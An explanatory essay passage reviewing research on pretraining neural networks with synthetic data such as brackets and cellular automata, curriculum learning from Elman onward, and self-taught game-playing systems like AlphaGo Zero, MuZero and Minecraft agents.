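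Pretraining on nonsense can help if the practice task is suitable. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* (2021), networks practised on made-up words in random order before learning to summarise real documents, and did nearly as well as networks with ordinary pretraining. The paper suggests that much of the benefit of pretraining for summaries may come from better starting weights rather than from any knowledge of language. Random words had been useless in the Spanish experiment, but there the network had to predict the next word, and nothing in a random sequence helps with that. Summarising involves a lot of copying, which a network can practise on nonsense.

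In computer vision, *Pre-training without Natural Images* (Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues, 2021) replaced photographs with fractals, patterns that a formula generates. Nobody has to label them because, as *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) explains, the label is the setting of the formula that produced the picture, which the network learns to work out from the picture itself. Kataoka and colleagues' networks beat some that had been pretrained on ImageNet, but not in every test. *MoireDB* (2025), which generates interference fringes instead, points out that such images also avoid copyright problems.

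### What a network can learn from brackets

Recent work on language models mostly uses transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. A transformer has attention layers, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In this work, researchers first train the transformer briefly on artificial sequences, a stage they call pre-pretraining, and then pretrain it on text as usual.

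The simplest sequences are brackets. Suppose there are three kinds, and a program writes them at random. Half the time it opens a new bracket of any kind, and otherwise it closes one that is still open. The network has seen

$$(\;[\;]\;\{$$

and must predict what comes next. If brackets have to nest, only the most recent open bracket can close. In a "shuffled" version, they may cross, so any open bracket can.

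| Next symbol | Nested | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| a new opening bracket | 1/6 for each kind | 1/6 for each kind |
| } | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| ) | 0 | 1/4 |
| ] | 0 | 0 |

A network that knows only how common each symbol is gives all six a probability of 1/6, and its average error is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. With the right probabilities for the nested version, the average error falls to

$$\tfrac12 \ln 6 + \tfrac12 \ln 2 \approx 1.24.$$

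To get this right, the network has to exclude the square brackets, which are already paired, and identify which brackets are still open. If "}" comes next, only the first bracket is left to close.

Subjects and verbs can nest like brackets. In "The allegations that the mayor denied were true", "the mayor" and its verb, "denied", sit between "allegations" and its verb, "were". A network that has learned to keep track of open brackets may need fewer sentences to learn this pattern. Some languages also have pairs that cross, and Swiss German is the standard example.

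Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested the idea on a transformer with 160 million weights. They trained it on about 30 million tokens of shuffled brackets, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. Its final error on text was 3.741, compared with 3.780 without the brackets. Replacing the brackets with random numbers, or with a language in which every string repeats itself, gave a worse result than no preparation. The benefit shrank when they imitated the frequencies of short runs of brackets but dropped the matching rule.

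In another control, a first phase on held-out web text lowered the error to 3.754, about two-thirds of the improvement seen with brackets. Much of the gain in this experiment may therefore come from having a separate first phase of any sensible kind.

With a billion weights, the model trained first on brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens, brackets included, to reach the error that the ordinary model reached after 1.63 billion. That is 33% fewer tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. But the result comes from a single run, and 1.63 billion tokens is very little text for a model of that size, since the usual recommendation is around 20 tokens per weight. In the small model, using far more brackets than the best amount did harm.

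### Sorting and cellular automata

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained models on the output of other simple procedures, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. After just 2.1 million tokens of this data, a model with about 124 million weights needed only 55% of the usual 655 million tokens of web text to reach the same error. The figure was 67% for program code and 86% for simple mathematics. They also saw improvements in models with up to 1.3 billion weights and in training runs of about 10 billion tokens.

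Their smallest experiments show most clearly what such data can teach. A tiny transformer found the right value in a list of thirty labelled values about 10% of the time. After training on nested brackets, it was right 98% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the symbols within the best training sequences, the benefit disappeared.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used more varied training data. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps, with one rule setting each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The grids were 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states, and a small random neural network supplied a new rule for every sequence. The language model was given the grid at successive steps and predicted what followed. Because the rule changed with each sequence, the model couldn't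 memorise it and had to infer it from the steps it had just seen.

Models with 400 million to 3 billion weights first trained on 164 million tokens of automata data. The largest then trained on 98 billion tokens of text. It ended with about 6% lower perplexity than a model trained without the automata and learned 1.6 times as fast, which works out to around 37 billion fewer tokens. Its lead in speed grew during training. Starting with automata also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of real text, ten times as much data. Gains on reasoning tests were mixed. In school mathematics, the share of problems that a smaller model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

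### Whether the savings last

In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages, with three random starting points for each set-up. I count 48 combinations of language, brackets and vocabulary for their smallest models.

Of these, 20 gained in all three runs, 6 lost in all three, and 22 gained or lost depending on the starting point. English was the most consistent, gaining in all three runs in seven of its eight combinations. Results from a single run, such as the 33% saving, therefore deserve some caution.

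Two larger studies from the autumn of 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion weights. The bracket phase used about a billion tokens. On a mixture of mostly web text, a 3-billion-weight model that had started with brackets averaged 62.3 on ten tests after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion, a saving of at least 21 billion tokens. The advantage was about as large at 100 billion tokens as at 21 billion. With 7 billion weights, it fell from 1.3 points to 0.6 on average, though it was 1.0 at the end of the longest run. A first phase on ordinary text made hardly any difference, so the extra training steps don't explain the gain.

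In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues first reproduced one of Lee's results, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from automata. They then made the random starting values for the word representations fifty times smaller. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the automata no longer gave any advantage.

They also tested whether the computing time would be better spent on text. In their experiments, spending it on artificial data never made the model significantly better at predicting text than spending it on text did. This held even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them, and also for a model with 881 million weights and a budget of 50 billion tokens. When the artificial phase was in addition to the full training on text, it did help at 50 million and 100 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a child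 encounters. By a billion tokens, the benefit was gone, provided that the model had good starting weights.

| Study | Weights | Length of ordinary run, in tokens | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 124 million | 655 million | 45% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.63 billion | 33% |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | 98 billion | about 38% |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3 billion | 84 billion | at least 25% |
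| Stern and colleagues | 881 million | 50 billion | none |

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well a model predicts text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues mainly used test scores. But Yamaguchi and colleagues tried only one scheme for the starting weights, and most of their results come from single runs. The figure of 21 billion tokens is best treated as provisional until somebody repeats their experiment with better starting weights. Stern and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 3 billion weights.

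### Which parts of the network benefit

Attention heads are the separate units within an attention layer. Hu and colleagues identified the half that mattered most for brackets and disabled the rest. After training on text, the network predicted text better with this half than with a random half, which suggests that it had reused the mechanisms it had learned for brackets.

Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network before training it on text. Resetting the attention layers removed most of the benefit of pretraining, while keeping the feed-forward layers worsened performance on web text. Pretraining on automata had produced 22 times as many attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token as random weights did. These heads let a model continue a pattern it has seen once before.

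Jiang and colleagues also found that attention layers carried more of the benefit for pure program code, but for ordinary language the feed-forward layers did. When they transferred only the feed-forward layers, the model needed 42% of the usual text instead of 55%. Nobody has explained the conflict. The type of artificial data may matter, since Lee's automata and Jiang's sorted lists train different skills.

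It is also unclear what the skill is. Hu and colleagues thought that brackets prepare a network for grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent improvement in grammar, but their models got better at repeating a list of words from earlier in a text, in all twelve combinations of model size and training text. The largest gains came on tests where the answer depends on the preceding passage. They concluded that brackets teach a network to retrieve information from a distance. Removing duplicates from a list requires less retrieval, because the network only has to track whether a number has appeared, not where. This exercise lowered the average score of their 3-billion-weight models by 7.2 points, although Jiang and colleagues had found it useful in small models.

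A simpler explanation might be that pretraining gives the starting weights a better size. Jiang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The benefit largely vanished, so the arrangement matters. This finding is compatible with Stern's result if a network with good starting weights soon learns the same skills from text. Stern and colleagues also found that models quickly lost their ability to predict brackets or automata once training on text began. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training preserved the ability but didn't significantly improve how well the models predicted text.

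### How much text is left to read

The program that generates the brackets is about fifty lines long, so whatever a network learns from its output must follow from very little information. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a formula for the starting weights might one day replace the artificial phase. Zador's argument about the genome is similar, since a short rule can specify useful wiring but not a list of facts. This part of pretraining may have a real shortcut, because its data doesn't depend on anyone's experience or writing.

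But the part looks small. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more than any of these experiments used. If the saving stayed at 21 billion tokens at Qwen3's scale, it would be about 0.06% of the total. If it stayed at 25%, the model would still need 27 trillion tokens. The experiments don't show which is closer to the truth, and Stern's results suggest that even the smaller saving may be too high an estimate.

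Schank's knowledge premise survives this fairly well. Training on brackets can teach a network to look for whatever is still open, but not that a customer who has ordered is still waiting for his food. The artificial data supplies something like the general machinery in Schank's own programs, which was useless without a script. The premise needs a small correction if it means that everything a machine gains from its long training is knowledge of the world. Some of the text in an ordinary training run apparently serves to teach the network how to use text, and a few million tokens of sorted numbers can teach some of the same skill.

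## Whether the order of learning matters

Training a network on brackets before text is a crude way to order what it learns. Schank's premise about order is much stricter. It requires each new piece of knowledge to follow from what the learner already knows and to be only slightly above the learner's present level.

Language models look like a direct counterexample. Before pretraining, a program typically cuts the text into pieces a few thousand tokens long and shuffles them, so their order doesn't depend on what the network has already learned. The network may get a page of patent law before its first nursery rhyme, when its weights are still nearly random.

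The models learn without careful ordering, so it can't be strictly necessary. It might still help, and researchers have been testing this since the early 1990s.

### Starting small

*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) described a network that learned an artificial language only if it started small. The language had about two dozen words and no articles, and its sentences could contain clauses inside clauses, as in "boy who chases dogs sees girls". The network read one word at a time and predicted the next, with a running memory of what it had read. To predict "sees" rather than "see", it had to keep track of the singular "boy" and ignore the plural "dogs".

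Elman first trained the network on the whole language at once. The network failed to learn it, even with different starting weights and designs. He then divided the training into five phases, each with 10,000 new sentences that the network went through five times. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of complex ones rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase, reaching 100% in the fifth. With this training, the network learned the language and could handle new sentences.

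Children don't get lessons like this, because they hear complicated sentences from the start. In a second simulation, Elman therefore used the full language throughout and changed the network instead. At first he wiped its running memory after every three or four words. He lengthened the interval in each phase and finally stopped wiping it. The first phase took twelve passes instead of five, but the final result was just as good.

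Elman's explanation was that the sentences vary in four ways at once: in the type of word, in number, in whether a verb takes an object, and in how deeply the clauses nest. Faced with all four, the network got stuck on a compromise that was often right. Simple sentences have no nesting, so the network could learn the other three first, which left fewer wrong solutions to try later. A short memory has the same effect, because the network can't connect the distant parts of a long sentence. Elman suggested that a child's limited memory might help for the same reason.

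He also knew that starting small can go badly wrong. His example was XOR, the problem of the two diners, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them has paid. If the trainer holds back the case in which both have paid, the network learns to answer "yes" when at least one has. That rule fits every case in its training so far, and when the missing case is added, the network typically can't correct the rule. Schank's premise leaves out the danger that an early lesson can be too simple.

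### A replication that failed

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), Douglas Rohde and David Plaut of Carnegie Mellon University tried to repeat Elman's main result with languages a little more like English. In Elman's language, almost any noun could go with any verb. Rohde and Plaut added restrictions based on meaning. For example, anybody can walk, but only a person can walk something else, and that something has to be a dog. They made six versions of the language, which differed in how far these restrictions applied between a noun and the clause describing it. One version, like Elman's, had no such restrictions.

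Half of the networks trained throughout on a mixture with 75% complex sentences. The rest started with simple sentences and worked up to the same mixture. Both groups made 26 passes through 10,000 sentences. There were twenty runs for each combination, or 240 in all.

Starting small did worse overall, and it didn't do better with any of the six languages. Its disadvantage grew as the restrictions applied more widely. Rohde and Plaut thought this happened because the words in the middle of a real sentence are usually related to the words at both ends. If a clause describes something that barks, the main verb is unlikely to be "sings". A network can learn these short links first and use them to find the longer ones, and theirs did so without anyone arranging it. Networks that began with simple sentences learned patterns that they later had to revise.

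The researchers did find one case where starting small helped. They used only complex sentences and removed every connection between a clause and the sentence around it, even agreement in number, which made the language unlike any human one. The error was then 0.064 for networks that had started small and 0.105 for the others.

Elman's settings probably explain part of the disagreement. His starting weights were between −0.001 and 0.001, while Rohde and Plaut used a range a thousand times wider. When they adopted settings close to his, their networks' squared error was about 0.1, compared with 0.004 under their own. With such tiny weights, a network's memory has almost no influence on its predictions at first, so the network may have had little to learn from. But even with these settings, starting with the full language was slightly better (0.088 against 0.107), so they never reproduced the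 benefit Elman reported.

Elman also judged the network's predictions against a poor standard, word frequencies counted from sample sentences. Rohde and Plaut calculated the true probabilities from the grammar, and found that their networks' predictions were closer to these than counts from 250,000 sentences were.

In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) extended the comparison to limited memory. They found that it wasn't necessary either, and that it also hindered learning as the languages became more like English. Elman's result now looks like a special case at best.

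### Curricula and the time available

In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea as "curriculum learning". One of their networks was trained to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and did best when it spent the first half of its training on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Another network ranked the words that might come next in a text. It began with the 5,000 most common words, and its vocabulary grew in steps to 20,000. The average logarithm of the right word's rank was 2.78, compared with 2.83 without the curriculum, which means the right word typically came about 16th instead of 17th. The difference was statistically significant but small.

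Later experiments disagreed, and some researchers even recommended starting with the hardest examples. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 networks on photographs to find out why. They gave each photograph a score for difficulty, and a pacing function $g(t)$ set how many photographs were in use at step $t$. The network then trained on the $g(t)$ easiest. A simple choice is

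$$g(t) = N \min\!\left(1,\; b + (1-b)\,\frac{t}{aT}\right),$$

where $N$ is the size of the collection and $T$ the length of training. With 50,000 photographs, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the network starts with the easiest 10,000 and gets the last of the hard ones after 80% of its training.

Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. Many of these combinations beat the average ordinary run. But the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average by luck, so they also made 540 ordinary runs, divided them into 180 groups of three and took the best group. No order had a significant advantage over that group. Many earlier successes with curricula may be partly due to the same kind of luck.

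Starting with easy examples did help when training was short, and the shorter the training, the more it helped. The shortest runs were a single pass through the photographs, much as language models go through their text roughly once. Starting with easy examples also helped a great deal when the researchers scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. But with 20% or 60% scrambled, the best schedules never used the wrongly labelled photographs, so the benefit came from leaving out bad examples.

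A mathematical model in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) fits the result for short training. In the model, the network has to find a small useful signal among many irrelevant details, and an example is easier if those details vary less. A curriculum speeds up learning but hardly changes the final result. For some settings, starting with either easy or hard examples helps, which may be why people have recommended both.

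### The order of text

Curricula were popular in the first BabyLM Challenge, where models trained on about as many words as a child hears. A team from Cambridge, for example, tried enlarging the vocabulary gradually, sorting the text by difficulty and making the prediction task harder over time. Some of these changes helped on particular tests, but none helped consistently.

A more recent method, presented in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025), has done better on limited data. It sorts examples by their estimated influence on what a model learns. These orders beat random order by up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and up to 4.62 for another. The paper attributes the gains to the mechanics of training rather than to any resemblance to a child's development. Estimating influence also requires a model that has already trained on the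 material without the curriculum.

The gains are smaller with more text. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports improvements of up to 3.5% when a curriculum serves as a warm-up before ordinary shuffled training. Some models that followed a strict order to the end got worse in the last steps. The researchers took the text that three of these models had been trained on up to their best point, shuffled it and trained new models on it. The new models beat those trained on all the text in random order, but not those trained on the same selection in order. So leaving out the hardest text helped, and so did training on the rest in order.

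Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, compared orders over much longer training. Their models had between 14 million and a billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. They sorted fixed pieces of text by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. In the smallest models, random order made training less stable because the corrections varied more between batches of text. The difference was smaller at 410 million weights. The direction of the order mattered too, since a small model lost much of its advantage in accuracy when they reversed the verb-variety order.

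Elgaar and Amiri's difficulty scores roughly matched what is hard for neural networks to learn, but not what a child would find hard. The low-scoring texts, which the models saw first, included a lot of program code. Sorting by word frequency also moved web pages towards the end, so the subject matter changed during training along with the difficulty. Elgaar and Amiri therefore don't claim to have isolated the effect of difficulty.

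Laboratories use order more practically, by saving selected text for the end of training. The Allen Institute for AI trained the 7-billion-weight version of its OLMo 2 model on about 4 trillion tokens, then on a much smaller selection with more mathematics and high-quality writing. The second stage raised its average score on ten tests from about 53 to 63, and its score in school mathematics from 24% to about 67%. The gain doesn't isolate the effect of order, because much of the mathematics was new to the model. In a fairer comparison, Steven Feng and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2024 that training in two phases, with better data in the second, gave 3.4% higher average accuracy than random order.

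However, when the best text is saved for last, the network usually learns least from it, because training programs tend to shrink the corrections towards zero at the end. In 2025 Kairong Luo and colleagues kept the corrections larger and averaged the weights from several late points in training. With the text sorted from worst to best, this improved the average score of a 1.5-billion-weight model by 1.64% over random order.

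Schank could fairly object that none of these experiments tested his premise, because sorting text by the variety of its verbs is not the same as "lovingly" fitting each piece to what the learner already knows. But the models became useful without such care, and ordering large amounts of text has improved results by a few per cent at best.

### What networks learn first

A better defence of Schank is that networks learn in an order of their own. Wu and colleagues tested 142 combinations of network design and training method, and recorded when each network began to recognise each photograph correctly and continued to do so. Networks of similar design learned the photographs in much the same order, although the computer had shuffled them. In 2022 Leshem Choshen and colleagues found that language models with different designs, starting weights and training text learned points of English grammar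 in roughly the same sequence. Elgaar and Amiri used a statistical method to divide training into phases, and their models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of the text. The order of the text mainly changed how long each phase lasted.

Some skills also depend on simpler ones. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in 2022 for repeating a pattern from earlier in the text, which language models do constantly. Suppose a story mentions a Mr Darnley, whose name consists of the tokens "Darn" and "ley". When "Darn" appears again, the model should predict "ley", even if the name was not in its training data.

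In a transformer, one attention head can't easily do this alone. It can search earlier positions for a match for the current token, but it will find the first "Darn", and the answer is one position later. Nothing stored at "ley" yet shows which token came before it, so a head in an earlier layer has to copy information about the preceding token into each position. A head in a later layer can then look for the position that follows "Darn", find "ley" and predict it.

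Olsson and colleagues compared models of different depths. Those with two or more layers acquired the skill rather suddenly, early in training, and became much better at using the preceding text at the same moment. One-layer models never acquired it, because they had no earlier layer to pass on information about the preceding token. The researchers then changed the design so that each position automatically received some of this information. One-layer models could now learn the skill, and two-layer models learned it sooner. This is good evidence that having to learn the simpler skill first had delayed the more complicated one.

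But the learning isn't as sequential as Schank supposed. Linnea Evanson and colleagues (2023) trained 48 models from scratch and compared their progress with that of 54 young children. The models mastered language skills in a consistent order that partly matched the children's. Yet even the skills they mastered last began to improve in the first steps of training.

Early training can also leave lasting damage. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained networks on blurred photographs, then switched to sharp ones and continued training for a long time. The networks recovered if the switch came early, but if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes through the training data, they never fully caught up and, in the worst cases, made about three times as many errors as normal. This resembles what happened to the kittens that grew up with one eye shut, although a network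 has no biological clock. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs recovered completely.

The experiment only partly supports Schank. The early material clearly matters, but a blurred photograph is a simplified one, so the damage came from spending too long on an easy version of the task. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found a related problem in 2020, which is that fitting new material to old isn't always an advantage. They trained a network on half of a set of photographs and then on all of them. It ended up about 52% accurate on new photographs, compared with 56% for a network trained on the full set from the start.

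### Plans to send machines to school

In the mid-2010s, two groups proposed teaching a machine through planned lessons. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, described a "kindergarten" for a machine that starts out knowing nothing. Its world, including walls, water and objects such as a pear, would exist only as text. A program called the Teacher would set tasks, answer simple questions and give a reward of 1 or −1. Each skill would prepare the machine for the next, so one that had mastered addition should find subtraction easy. The researchers wanted the kindergarten mainly to make the machine good at learning, and it would then get most of its knowledge from people and the internet.

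*A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) sets out a similar plan for the company GoodAI. Its example is a newborn child given the task of getting to the airport. She would almost certainly never manage it by trying things at random, because there are too many possible actions. If she first learns to crawl, walk and open doors, she has far fewer possibilities left to try.

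The airport example is convincing because the only reward is at the airport, so a beginner who never gets there learns nothing from her attempts. In pretraining on text, the network gets a correction at every token, even when the text is far too difficult for it, so order should matter less.

Facebook released software for the kindergarten in 2016, and GoodAI used it in a public competition the next year. This work did not produce the machine Mikolov and colleagues had hoped for, one that could look up the density of gold or suggest how to begin studying reinforcement learning. Chatbots can now do both, but they learned to by pretraining on shuffled text. GoodAI later built an assistant on top of a pretrained language model.

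### The teacher's order and the learner's

Schank didn't distinguish between the order in which a teacher presents material and the order in which a learner acquires skills. Networks have turned out to be able to learn from text without a teacher choosing its order. They still seem to learn some skills before others, at least when one skill is built from others, but this happens without anyone planning the lessons.

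Shuffled text allows this because a network can learn different things from the same sentence at different stages of training. A new network can learn little more from "The mayor denied the allegations" than that "the" is common. Later it can learn from similar sentences that a noun tends to follow "the", and much later that mayors deny allegations. At each stage, it learns whatever is slightly above its present level. Schank's school put him off Dickens for ten years by assigning it too early, but a network trained on Dickens too early still learns something, such as how commas are used, and the early exposure doesn't stop it from learning more from Dickens later.

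Some early text is still wasted if the network reads each text only once. It learns almost nothing about patents from a page of patent law that comes in the first hour, so the collection needs to contain enough later pages on the subject. This may be one reason why selected text helps more near the end of training.

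## Learning without human examples

Even shuffled text is a record of what people have seen, done and thought. A machine that gathered its own experience wouldn't need that record, and might do better without it because it wouldn't copy people's mistakes. The board game Go allows the clearest comparison, because Google's AI company DeepMind built strong Go programs both with and without human games.

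### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points and try to surround the most territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games. One of its networks learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to predict who would win. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that AlphaGo also relied on some hand-crafted Go features. In March 2016, a version now known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

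*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started from random weights and was trained without human games. Its single network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move and a forecast $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue. At every step of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

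$$Q + c\,\frac{P}{1+N}.$$

$P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $Q$ is the average forecast for the positions the move led to. The factor $c$ sets how much the search explores. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives a high probability, but tries others once it has tried these many times. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages this forecast into the $Q$ of every move that led there.

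Suppose that only three moves are worth considering:

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Search probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1,200 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 300 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 100 | 0.06 |

The network slightly preferred B, but the simulations showed that A leads to better positions. The program chooses a move using the search probabilities, and then does the same for the other side. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, and the result $z$ is 1 or −1. Training then reduces the error

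$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_i \pi_i \ln p_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ are the search probabilities and $p_i$ the network's own. (A small penalty on large weights is left out here.) If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who went on to lose, the first part is $(-1-0.2)^2 = 1.44$. The second part is about 0.96. Correcting the weights makes the forecast more pessimistic and shifts probability from B to A. The next search starts from a slightly better network, so it finds better moves, and the network learns from those in turn.

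AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games. The program still accumulated its experience, but a computer could play the games quickly.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later played new ones more often. But it learned "ladders", a kind of chase across the board, only late in its training, though beginners learn them in their first lessons.

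### How much the human games held AlphaGo back

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), said the results suggest that self-taught systems can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

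The score of 100–0 exaggerates the harm done by human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. The researchers rated their programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time:

| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | yes | 4,858 |
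| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | no | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network without search | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used nearly the same algorithm and design as AlphaGo Zero but kept the human games and hand-crafted features. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero, which used neither, was rated another 327 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from better methods. Starting from human games was a slight disadvantage at the highest level of play, but AlphaGo Master still beat the best professionals 60–0.

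In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and a leading shogi program after less than two. These times are a little misleading, since 5,000 specialised processors were generating games, and a single processor would need more than two years to do four hours of that work. Chess players also complained that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind repeated the match under fairer conditions in 2018, and AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

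### Marcus's objection

The papers described this as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought this overstated the case. His *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

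By this standard, AlphaGo Zero started with a good deal built in. Its programmers supplied the rules and the layout of the board. Its convolutional layers treat a pattern of stones the same way wherever it occurs, and its training used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected. People also wrote the procedure for searching through possible moves, so the program didn't learn it. The ratings support Marcus on this last point, since the trained network without search was rated lower than AlphaGo Fan.

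DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had much less built in than AlphaGo, with no rules and no search. Marcus suspected, without direct evidence, that the company had tried the Atari system on Go and that it had failed. He concluded that AlphaGo showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". He also pointed out that AlphaGo couldn't switch to a board of another size, or try to lose, without more training.

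Later work answered part of this. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of Go and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, whose search does not use the rules of the game either. MuZero turns the current position into a list of numbers. One part of its network predicts how a move would change these numbers and what reward it would bring, and another predicts good moves and the final result. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and it beat the previous best average score on 57 Atari games.

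MuZero still has a built-in search, but it matters much less in the video games, where MuZero played well even with a single simulation per move. The main version trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed.

Marcus was right that "tabula rasa" is the wrong phrase for AlphaZero, but its designers mostly built in a way of looking ahead, which contains almost no advice about good moves. Stockfish had many hand-written features for such things as pawn structure and king safety, and AlphaZero learned to play without any of them. It learned nearly all of its chess knowledge from experience, as one would expect from Schank's knowledge premise.

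Marcus's doubt about other subjects is more serious, because board games are unusually convenient for learning, and a subject like restaurants has no comparable simulator. A computer can easily play millions of board games, and the rules determine who won. When a program plays itself, its opponent is always about as good as it is, so even a beginner wins half its games and can learn from them.

A program that learns by playing itself also learns only about situations that come up in those games. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly this way, was stronger than any human, but in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 out of 15 games against it. He slowly encircled a group of its stones, a trick that another program had found. KataGo failed to notice the danger, which human players can usually see.

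Customs are harder still, because a machine can't discover them by itself. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program from scratch on Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. It was extremely strong in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game it did badly among players that had learned from human games, apparently because it had developed habits that didn't fit theirs. Similarly, a machine that practised dining only with copies of itself might settle on paying before the meal, which would work among the copies but might not match what people do.

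### Looking for diamonds in Minecraft

The video game *Minecraft* is more open-ended than Go. The player starts with nothing in a landscape of blocks that is different every time. To get a diamond, the player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used videos of people playing Minecraft to train a network to play it. The videos didn't show which keys the players had pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. A separate network learned from these recordings to infer the players' actions from the pictures, and it labelled 70,000 hours of internet video. The main network then learned to imitate the players in those videos. After further training with rewards,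 it made a diamond pickaxe, which is hard even for experienced players, in 2.5% of ten-minute games. A network that started from random weights learned almost nothing from the same training with rewards. Pressing random keys hardly ever fells a tree, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to play Minecraft without examples of human play. It learns to predict what will happen next in the game and then practises in the situations it predicts. In the version published in 2025, every training run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, about eight weeks of continuous play, though most games ended without one.

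The two results aren't directly comparable. Baker's network had to drag items around a menu with a mouse, while DreamerV3 could craft a tool with one command. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster, because an untrained system pressing random keys seldom holds one down for long enough. Both systems received rewards for the intermediate steps. DreamerV3 could do without human examples partly because people had helped it in another way, by making the early successes easier to reach.

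Later in 2025, Hafner and two colleagues returned to human recordings, training Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of play. It practised only in its own predictions of the game, not in the game itself. Using a mouse and keyboard, it found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long games. The success rate is low, but systems that control robots or laboratory equipment might need to learn this way because their early mistakes are expensive.

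### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

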